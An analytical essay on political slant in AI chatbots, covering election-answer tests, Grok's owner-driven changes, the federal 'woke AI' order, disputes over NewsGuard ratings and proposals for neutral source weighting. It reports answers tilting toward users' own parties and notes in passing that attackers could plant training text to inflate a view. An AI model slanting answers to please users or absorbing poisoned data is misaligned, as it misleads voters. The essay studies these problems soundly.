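*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University, tested slant under more natural conditions. Just before the US midterm elections, 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies scored each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

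With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Two answers to the same question always differ a little, so the researchers compared the effect of memory with the difference between two answers given with memory off. Memory added only about a tenth of a point to that difference on the seven-point scale. The change is very small for any one reader, but it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. These figures are preliminary. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources cited, and attribute the tilt to what the answers emphasised. Better source ratings would not correct a slant in emphasis.

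In a Princeton test, ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Models behave very differently when a tester forbids them to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a test by the design studio Convovo in nearly 500 races. When told to name one candidate, Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton result supports that objection.

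A forced choice also exaggerates weak preferences. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards one party in every race could pick that party's candidate every time, just as a model with an overwhelming preference could. The 92 and 97 percent figures therefore show which way each model leans, but not how strongly.

Convovo's test did record sources. Besides nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23 percent, and X for 41 percent. These sources may have led Grok to choose the Republican, or Grok may have searched for material that supported a choice it was already likely to make. Giving both models the same documents would help distinguish between these explanations.

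Answers to voters' practical questions are easier to protect from slant. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT now gets American registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local election officials. OpenAI has chosen the authority for these questions in advance, so the model has no competing sources to weigh, but no comparable authority exists for disputes over a candidate's record.

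Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on just over 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral and compared it with the parties' positions. Five models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and none consistently favoured a single party. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. Because the political centre differs between Sweden and the United States, the same answers could count as centrist in one country and slanted in the other.

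### The complaint about left-leaning outlets

American conservatives complain about the sources chatbots use. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group that monitors the media, told Fox News that chatbots "disproportionately rely on left-wing media and politically charged sources". Fox tested this by asking Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude about the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Maine, just after it had published a story about offensive comments he made on Reddit years earlier.

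Gemini listed four favourable developments before referring vaguely to scrutiny of Platner's "past online footprint", and cited a CNN video. ChatGPT said the Reddit posts were back at the centre of the campaign and described how Republicans were using them, but did not say what was in them. Its first source on the matter was a paywalled local newspaper article. Claude mentioned an old post in which Platner claimed to have become a communist, citing an earlier Fox article, but left out the newer story. Schneider said that Grok did credit Fox's report.

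The answers seem to have left out something a Maine voter might want to know. But one question about one candidate isn't enough to tell whether the cause was political preference, a slow search index, or a summary that happened to be poor. Fox was also checking whether chatbots had picked up its own recent story. It would be fairer to ask the same question about many candidates from both parties, each with a recent and equally well-documented scandal, and count how often the assistant described the scandal.

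The Media Research Center's other examples are weaker. It reported that in January ChatGPT denied that anyone named Charlie Kirk had been assassinated. Kirk, a conservative activist, was killed in September 2025, so a model with older training data could make that mistake if it didn't search the web. The Center also objected that Claude rejected the idea of writing the First Amendment into AI companies' policies. That complaint is about an opinion and has no bearing on how Claude treats newspapers.

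Google replied that Gemini "is designed to offer neutral responses", a statement of intent that doesn't explain the Platner answer. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Fox.

Other evidence supports part of the complaint. In the AllSides experiment described earlier, models chose right-leaning articles less often, especially when they saw the outlets' names. But a lopsided citation count does not by itself establish partisan bias. Suppose a search returns 60 pages from left-leaning outlets, 80 percent of them accurate, and 20 from right-leaning outlets, 60 percent of them accurate. An assistant that cited every accurate page and nothing else would cite 48 left-leaning pages and 12 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 4 to 1, without considering politics. If the ratio were 8 to 1, something else would have to explain the excess.

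That explanation might be commercial. An assistant may favour publishers that license their work to its developer, and if most of those publishers lean one way, its citations will too. Fox points to a 2024 deal between OpenAI and The Atlantic. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, hoped to shape the industry and regretted that Facebook's news feed had once given established brands no more weight than others.

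Fox also recounts that Malia Marks, a doctoral student at Cambridge, asked ChatGPT where to submit an opinion article. It said that the piece would suit the New York Post but warned that publishing there would reduce Marks's credibility among academics. That may well be an accurate prediction of how academics would react. But the model would show partisan bias if it also rated the Post's reporting as less reliable because academics look down on the paper.

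### What happened when xAI changed Grok

Musk's efforts to shift Grok's politics are the clearest case of a developer deliberately changing an assistant's answers. According to Brookings, when a user asked Grok in July 2025 to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The version released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

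Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of Grok's political changes, though a rewritten system prompt could also explain such a quick correction. The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. Hall writes that hasty changes also led Grok to embrace the name "MechaHitler" and a range of extreme views.

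The biggest threat to civilization is a matter of opinion, so the change in Grok's answer isn't evidence that it had begun to weigh sources better or worse. Grok's factual verdicts also didn't simply follow its owner's politics, since the 2025 fact-checks on X described earlier went against Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'.

Later tests disagree about where the changes left Grok. They used different versions, so some of the variation may reflect further changes by xAI.

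| Test of Grok | Result |
|---|---|
| Brookings, Political Compass Test, 2025 | Clearly to the right of an earlier version |
| Brookings, Pew quiz, 2025 | "Establishment liberal", on the left |
| Hall and colleagues' user ratings, late summer 2025 | Furthest left of the major models |
| Anthropic's paired prompts, 2025 | 96% even-handed |
| Barmettler, Swiss questionnaire | Left of centre, like the other models |
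| Barmettler, Swiss referenda | Voted no on 45 of 48 proposals |
| Chalmers, Swedish issues, 2026 | Unlike the other five on migration, crime and gender |
| Convovo, forced vote, October 2026 | Republican in 92% of answers |

The version that Brookings tested moved right on one quiz but still scored on the left on the other, so differences between versions can't explain all the variation in results. Correcting individual answers that the owner dislikes probably leaves a model's replies to other questions much as they were. To remove a slant, a developer would need to measure it across many topics and kinds of request before and after each change.

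### The federal order on "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence slant through its own purchases. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is meant to limit agencies to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings notes that the order defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

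The two requirements can conflict. Suppose an official asks an assistant whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race, and the best studies find that some do. A truth-seeking model would report the finding, but a strict reader of the order might call the answer ideological. In late 2025, Hall objected that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to keep the effort from becoming censorship.

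The order's effect on assistants is hard to isolate. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their evaluations within four months of it, and Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as highlighting its neutrality while the administration intensified its campaign. But Anthropic had been reporting political bias results for its models since February 2025, before the order. Brookings found no sign that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative, but it ran its tests only months after the order, so they could not cover models trained later.

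Federal purchasing rules apply only to what agencies buy. Developers can give the same model different instructions for different customers, and Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values. A company could therefore sell the government a version that meets the order's terms and leave its public assistant unchanged.

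## The argument over whether reliability weighting can be politically neutral

The AI models that federal agencies buy must now be ideologically neutral, but people mean at least three different things by neutrality. Some call a rating system neutral if it holds every outlet to the same standard of accuracy. Others call it neutral if outlets on the left and the right score about equally well. A third group judges the answers instead of the outlet ratings, and calls an answer neutral if people on both sides are equally likely to find it fair.

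### One set of outlets, three verdicts

Suppose a country has 50 outlets on side A and 50 on side B, and raters have checked a random sample of claims from each.

| Claims that were accurate | Outlets on side A | Outlets on side B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 35 | 20 |
| 80–89% | 10 | 15 |
| 70–79% | 3 | 10 |
| Below 70% | 2 | 5 |

A developer might tell an assistant to rely only on outlets that are right at least 80 percent of the time. If five outlets on side A and 15 on side B fall short, this single standard rejects three times as many outlets on side B as on side A.

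Equal results would require a different threshold for each side. Lowering side B's threshold to 70 percent leaves five failures on each side, but ten B outlets with accuracy in the 70s now pass while three A outlets with similar records fail. Raising side A's threshold to 90 percent gives 15 failures each, but it rejects ten A outlets that would have passed had they been on side B. In both cases the assistant treats equally accurate outlets differently because of their politics, which is partisan bias.

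The arithmetic is the same whichever party is side A. If A is the left, conservatives will object to the single threshold, and the two thresholds will favour right-leaning outlets. If A is the right, these roles are reversed.

The cutoff also makes the sides look more different than they are. If outlets in the four bands average 95, 85, 75 and 60 percent accuracy, side A's outlets average 90.4 percent and side B's 84.5. The cutoff turns this gap of about six points into a three-to-one gap in failures to meet it. An assistant that weighted each outlet by its accuracy would still trust side A's outlets somewhat more on average, but it wouldn't ignore a B outlet at 79 percent while fully trusting one at 80.

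The third meaning comes from *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), in which Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes "maximum equal approval" as the default for controversial questions. Researchers would ask people on each side whether a possible answer fairly represents their view among others, rather than whether it is the answer they wanted. Among the answers that both sides approve at the same rate, the assistant should give the one with the highest rate. For example, it should choose an answer that 55 percent of each side approve of over one that 20 percent of each side approve of, and over one that 85 percent of side A but only 35 percent of side B approve of.

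This rule can conflict with accuracy. Suppose the first answer says that a politician on side B took a bribe, as a court found, and the second calls the matter disputed. The rule then selects the second answer, which is less accurate. Stray expects this to be uncommon, because people who value accuracy will not approve of an answer that leaves out important evidence. That is plausible when people care more about the facts than about their party, but a rule is most needed in disputes where they don't. Stray also exempts questions with a reasonable consensus answer. Someone then has to decide whether the question of the bribe has one, and a party can make it look controversial by denying the verdict.

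### Are outlet ratings fair?

The best-known complaint about outlet ratings depends on the assumption that fair ratings would give liberal and conservative outlets equal average scores. The Media Research Center, a conservative monitoring group, compared NewsGuard's scores with AllSides' left-right labels. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reports that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than conservative ones. The Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias* gives the averages as 91 and 66 out of 100.

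A gap that large needs an explanation, but it isn't by itself evidence of unfairness. NewsGuard's raters may have judged conservative outlets too harshly, or the conservative outlets in the sample may have been less accurate. The left-leaning group also included USA Today and the Washington Post, both large general newspapers, so the gap may partly reflect the outlets' size and type.

The criteria could also produce such a gap without any difference in accuracy. Under NewsGuard's rules, an outlet that published nothing false but failed the tests on corrections (12.5 points), ownership (7.5) and authors' names (5) would lose 25 points. An outlet can fail the corrections test because NewsGuard finds no correction from the past year, so a small, careful outlet might fail because it had nothing to correct. Outlets that follow these practices are probably more accurate in general. But if one side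 has more small outlets, that side will lose more points on the corrections test, whether or not its reporting is worse.

*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) found that NewsGuard's ratings had been fairly stable since 2022 and that American sources scored consistently lower than those from other countries. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025), an announcement from the lead researcher's institute, adds that NewsGuard's database covers almost every high-traffic news site in the United States, Britain and Germany, and that the sites it misses don't lean consistently to one side. Lühring considers a built-in bias against conservative outlets unlikely, and attributes the low American scores to the many small partisan sites, especially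 on the right, that lack editorial practices and transparency.

This is good evidence that NewsGuard doesn't single out conservative sites for rating. It is weaker evidence that its scores are fair, because it takes NewsGuard's criteria as given. A rater could apply the same criteria for years and still penalise one side for something unrelated to accuracy. Researchers could test for this by checking a random sample of claims from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same score. If one side's outlets turned out to be more accurate, the scores would be unfair to that side.

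Other raters give some reassurance, because they evidently mark down left-leaning outlets too. In the composite of expert ratings by Lin and colleagues, the left-wing site Daily Kos scores 0.41, slightly below the right-wing Daily Caller at 0.47, and MSNBC scores only 0.59. But the right-wing Gateway Pundit scores 0.11, and a few examples can't establish that the experts are equally strict with both sides.

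In a more recent complaint about AI, Sibarium (2026) reports in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, that NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies for training since February 2023, and that it scores China Daily, which the Chinese government owns, more than twice as high as the American conservative outlet Newsmax. Under NewsGuard's criteria, a state-owned outlet that uncritically repeats its government's false claims does not always fail the test on false content. If it does, it may also fail the test on gathering and presenting information responsibly. An outlet that fails both loses 40 points in all, but it can still earn points for practices such as labelling advertisements and naming its authors.

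The comparison between China Daily and Newsmax is a serious objection to using such a score as a single weight. An assistant that trusted China Daily more than Newsmax on the treatment of Uyghurs would be wrong, whatever the two outlets' corrections policies. The comparison is much weaker evidence of bias towards the American left, because overrating Chinese state media doesn't favour Democrats.

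Sibarium also points out that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax". A rater who mistakes a true story for a hoax will mark down the outlet that reported it and may reward those that ignored it, so personal assumptions can affect even a test of accuracy. Brill's remark doesn't show that NewsGuard's analysts share his opinions, though.

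The dispute has also reached the courts. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025, after FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had accused the company of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, claiming the investigation was retaliation for its journalism. The FTC denies this. In April the agency dropped its demand because a settlement now barred three large advertising companies from steering clients' money according to journalistic standards unless a client explicitly asked. A judge refused to block the FTC's actions, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the company had suffered.

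All of this gives rating companies a reason to narrow the gap between their ratings of the parties' outlets, even where the gap is accurate, because their critics measure that gap. None of it tests whether the ratings are fair.

### Raters from both parties

Defenders of reliability weighting argue that raters can reduce the influence of their own politics by checking claims against evidence and including people from both parties. Ad Fontes Media, for instance, has a panel rate each article, with at least one analyst who identifies as left-leaning, one as centrist and one as right-leaning. According to the University of Northern Iowa's *accuracy and bias*, the analysts score the article separately, then compare scores and discuss any differences.

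The most important evidence on balanced raters is a study of Twitter by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, published in *Nature* in October 2024. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) reports that the researchers sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Trump and half Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group. Someone who judged neutrality by equal results would conclude that Twitter was biased.

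The researchers then compared the quality of the news the two groups had shared before the election. They chose 20 mainstream, 20 highly partisan and 20 fake news sites and had eight professional fact-checkers rate them. Since conservatives might distrust the fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from ordinary people. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that this panel had 970 members, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. The researchers found the same association in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. Some of this work concerned plainly false claims about COVID-19, so the result doesn't rest entirely on ratings of outlets.

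Twitter could therefore have suspended far more Trump supporters without considering anyone's politics, though the study doesn't establish that this is what happened. MIT Sloan stresses that the unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias in either direction, and that the sampled users don't represent conservatives or liberals in general. David Rand, one of the researchers, says the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often.

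A second study used Community Notes, where a note succeeds only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
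| Proposed notes that users rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

The last row gives a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The gap was wider among notes rated helpful than among proposed notes. If Democrats had caused it by flagging opponents indiscriminately, the requirement for agreement across viewpoints should have narrowed it. The requirement did filter out partisan flagging elsewhere. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were rated helpful. Republicans also didn't have more posts to flag, since Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample.

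The exact ratio is uncertain. It falls to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers use only one of their methods to identify users' parties, depending on which one. It also depends on which posts people noticed and chose to flag, so a party whose misleading posts spread further would attract more notes. Still, it would be hard to attribute the whole gap to biased fact-checkers, because no fact-checkers took part.

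Both studies are about what people share on social media, so they don't give an assistant a reason to distrust conservative newspapers as a group. The gap between the parties may also be temporary. *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* models two sides competing for public opinion and finds that the side that starts out less popular is more likely to resort to misinformation. If the model is right, the side with the worse record could change as the parties gain or lose popularity. An assistant should therefore judge each outlet on its own recent record, because a lower rating for a whole political side would be unfair to its accurate outlets and could soon be out of date.

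### What balanced raters can miss

Critics reply that a panel with equal numbers from each party can still be unfair. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet are equally accurate. Democratic raters give the left-leaning outlet 80 points and the right-leaning one 20, while Republican raters give them 40 and 70. The left-leaning outlet averages 60 and the right-leaning one 45, because the Democrats in this example are harsher towards the other side than the Republicans are. If the Republicans were the harsher group, the right-leaning outlet would score higher.

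The panel could correct this by rescaling each party's scores to have the same spread before averaging them. But that would also erase a real difference in accuracy that only one party was willing to admit. A better approach would be to ask raters for specific errors that others can check, so that a harsh score without evidence counts for little.

Raters from both parties can also share assumptions. They may have similar educations, work for the same company and consider the same institutions authoritative. Ad Fontes' analysts can change their scores after discussion, so three similar final scores aren't three independent judgments. The company could make its panels more informative by publishing the scores analysts gave before discussion.

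Balance hasn't ended complaints of bias. Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* responds to criticism from The Young Turks, a left-wing programme, and from the Media Research Center. Criticism from both sides is a poor sign of fairness, although it is sometimes taken as one. A rater could be unfair to the far left and the far right at once, or one of the two critics could be correct.

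Bias in choosing which claims to check is harder to correct than bias in judging them. Suppose two outlets each publish 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. Raters check 40 random claims from the first outlet and find 2 false ones. They check 40 suspicious-looking claims from the second and find 20 false ones. The first outlet appears to be 95 percent accurate and the second 50 percent, though both are 95 percent accurate and the raters judged every claim correctly. Politically balanced panels of raters don't fix this if the same person chooses the claims for everyone.

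Defenders can answer much of this by choosing claims at random. Critics can reply that most claims in a random sample would be undisputed, so an outlet could be wrong about every election and still score well. To prevent this, raters would have to give important claims more weight, and importance is partly a political judgment. One party might consider crimes by immigrants important, and the other police misconduct. Raters from each side could choose half of the topics, as long as they did so before seeing any scores.

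The critics' strongest argument is about omissions. Stray observes that even the most biased outlets rarely lie outright, because they can mislead people by how they select and frame true facts. A newspaper that reports every crime by one group and none by another may pass every accuracy check. NewsGuard penalises one-sided story selection, but only if the outlet doesn't disclose its point of view. That disclosure helps someone who reads the newspaper, but an assistant may pass on the selected facts without it.

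A defender can concede this and still favour weighting by accuracy. The newspaper is a good source for checking whether a particular crime happened. To estimate how common such crimes are, an assistant should use crime statistics and several other outlets, because even a perfectly accurate collection of stories isn't a representative sample. The assistant therefore needs to combine reliability weights with some check on coverage, which accuracy scores can't provide.

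The last objection is that many disputes mix facts and values. Stray asked a small Llama model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer concluded that it was not, another that it might be, and a third listed arguments on both sides. Reliable sources can help establish how many people died and what officials said, but they can't settle how to interpret the legal definition of genocide or whether to use the word before a court has ruled. An assistant that gave one answer because more of its trusted newspapers used the word would be treating those newspapers' judgment as a factual report.

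In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall argues that when the evidence is overwhelming, an assistant should say so. When the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, it should explain the main perspectives and the trade-offs between them. On the death penalty, for example, weighing sources by reliability can help an assistant judge whether executions deter murder, but not whether the state has a right to execute anyone. Hall acknowledges that deciding when evidence is settled is enormously difficult.

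Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no assistant can be fully neutral. They point out that a moderate position is itself a political position, that staying silent tends to help the stronger side, and that the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance. These arguments are strong on questions of value but weaker on questions of fact. If one newspaper reports turnout of 61 percent and another reports 66, an assistant has no moderate answer to adopt, and the midpoint of 63.5 percent would probably be wrong. Preferring accurate sources is a value too, but both sides claim to hold it, since each accuses the other's newspapers of getting things wrong.

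Fisher and colleagues also warn that information quality may differ between political viewpoints, so pursuing neutrality could mean including worse information. Equal results caused the same problem with the 100 outlets.

### False balance and the size of the audience

If a single accuracy standard can't satisfy everyone, an assistant could give several views or let users choose whom to trust. Either approach could create false balance by presenting a weak position as if it were as well supported as a strong one. But if a billion people use an assistant with a single standard, a mistake in its reliability weights misleads all of them in the same direction.

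Google's Gemini has shown false balance in practice. Hall recounts that when a user asked in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, Gemini called both bad and left the judgment to the individual, a mistake that Google quickly fixed. Yet CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025) cites a 2022 Pew poll in which 76 percent of American adults, but only 44 percent of journalists, said journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage. A developer who followed public demand might therefore produce more false balance.

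Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone, but had told them to include their own subjective thoughts. Trump won the popular vote that year by less than two points. The effect may fade before an election, but a shift of that size could matter if most voters used the same assistant. Some of the shift might be legitimate, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good evidence.

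Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to come closer to neutrality, without claiming to achieve it. The first four concern individual answers, the next three concern an assistant as a whole, and the last concerns the whole market. The two right-hand columns show how each one does on the tests of false balance and audience size.

| Technique | What it involves | Risk of false balance | With a billion users |
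|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Giving no answer | None | Everyone goes without an answer |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts but no direct answer | Low | Everyone gets the same evasive answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | High | One company decides which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | Low | The slant spreads, but with a warning |
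| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and topics alike | Depends on the answer | Everyone gets the same mistakes |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching the user's politics | Low, but it can confirm falsehoods | Different groups get different mistakes |
| System transparency | Publishing the assistant's known slants | None | Critics can find and report mistakes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many assistants with different slants | Low | Mistakes differ if the assistants really do |

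Fisher and colleagues also tested how often models presented several views when answering different kinds of questions. GPT-4o did so in 99.3 percent of its answers to questions of political opinion, where they wanted several views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 68.8 percent of its answers to 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted a direct answer. These models are old now, and GPT-4o classified all the answers, with human checkers agreeing only 75 percent of the time. The test still illustrates how an approach that suits open questions can carry over to other kinds. Whether this is false balance depends on whether one regards human rights as settled, and Fisher and colleagues call their choice of desired responses subjective.

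Presenting several views also requires deciding which ones to include. CJR reports that AllSides is developing an AI tool to show up to about ten positions on an issue, and that its staff have debated whether the tool should argue for the most horrible ones. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, chosen by how many people hold a view or are affected by it. On this approach, an assistant might give a user who believes the earth is flat the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the user would find the arguments for a round earth more convincing.

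Choosing positions by their popularity brings back the problem of a skewed information environment. Stray admits that an attacker could make a position look more widely held than it is by planting text in the training data. A propaganda network would then only need to make its story look like one side of a debate, whether or not the assistant judged it true. Developers could use opinion surveys to measure how many people hold a view, since surveys are much harder to flood than web pages.

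### Showing where the raters disagree

An assistant could report a disagreement only when it would change the answer, rather than giving every position equal space. Suppose one outlet affirms a claim, another denies it, and the assistant starts by giving the claim a 50 percent chance of being true. Democratic raters estimate that the first outlet is right 80 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. The weighting rule then gives the claim a 73 percent chance of being true. Republican raters estimate 65 and 75 percent, which lowers the chance to 38 percent. The assistant should then say that the answer depends on which outlet one trusts, and give the evidence for each.

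Now suppose the Democratic raters rate the two outlets 90 and 60 percent reliable, and the Republican raters rate them 80 and 65 percent. The chance that the claim is true is then 86 percent by the Democratic ratings and 68 percent by the Republican ones, so it is probably true by either set. The assistant can say so rather than present the matter as evenly balanced, but it should sound less certain than if both chances were 86 percent.

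This approach reduces false balance, but one party's raters could make any unwelcome report look disputed by giving very low scores to every outlet that published it. Preventing this would again require basing the scores on documented errors. The approach also works only if people read the explanation, and in the CNTI interviews few users checked an assistant's sources every time.

An assistant could give users more control by offering reliability ratings from several organisations and using whichever set they chose. This would reduce the power of any one company, and a conservative who distrusts NewsGuard would not have to rely on it. But many people would probably choose raters who favour their side, just as most liberals and conservatives chose a chatbot that favoured theirs when He and colleagues let them pick. If the assistant then called a false story true because the chosen raters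 trusted its source, it would be replacing false balance with a one-sided error.

An assistant could limit this damage by telling users when a different set of ratings would reverse its answer. The default would still matter a great deal, since many users would never change it. Stray similarly argues that even if there were many politically different assistants, each would still need a reasonable default, because no designer can decide in advance on the right position for every dispute in every country.

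Using several weightings can make it less common for large numbers of people to get the same question wrong. Suppose a billion people use one weighting that gives a wrong answer to 5 percent of questions. All of them get those questions wrong. Now suppose they divide equally among ten weightings that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. The average person gets twice as many wrong answers, but half or more of the users are wrong together on only about one question in 600. People who compared answers would also notice most of the mistakes.

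Whether that trade is worth making depends on the question. For a polling place or a drug dose, accuracy matters more, and one good authority is better than ten mediocre ones. For a disputed political event, it may be worth accepting extra errors to keep one company's mistake from spreading to the whole country. Hall similarly worries about what he calls an "expert"-driven monoculture. He wants outside organisations to check whether companies are open about how they settle such questions, but not to impose a single method.

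The advantage disappears if the weightings make the same mistakes. Fisher and colleagues note that most current models lean the same way, and ten assistants using the same licensed outlet ratings would in effect apply a single weighting. A developer who wanted real variety would need ratings from organisations with different staff, different methods and separately chosen claims.
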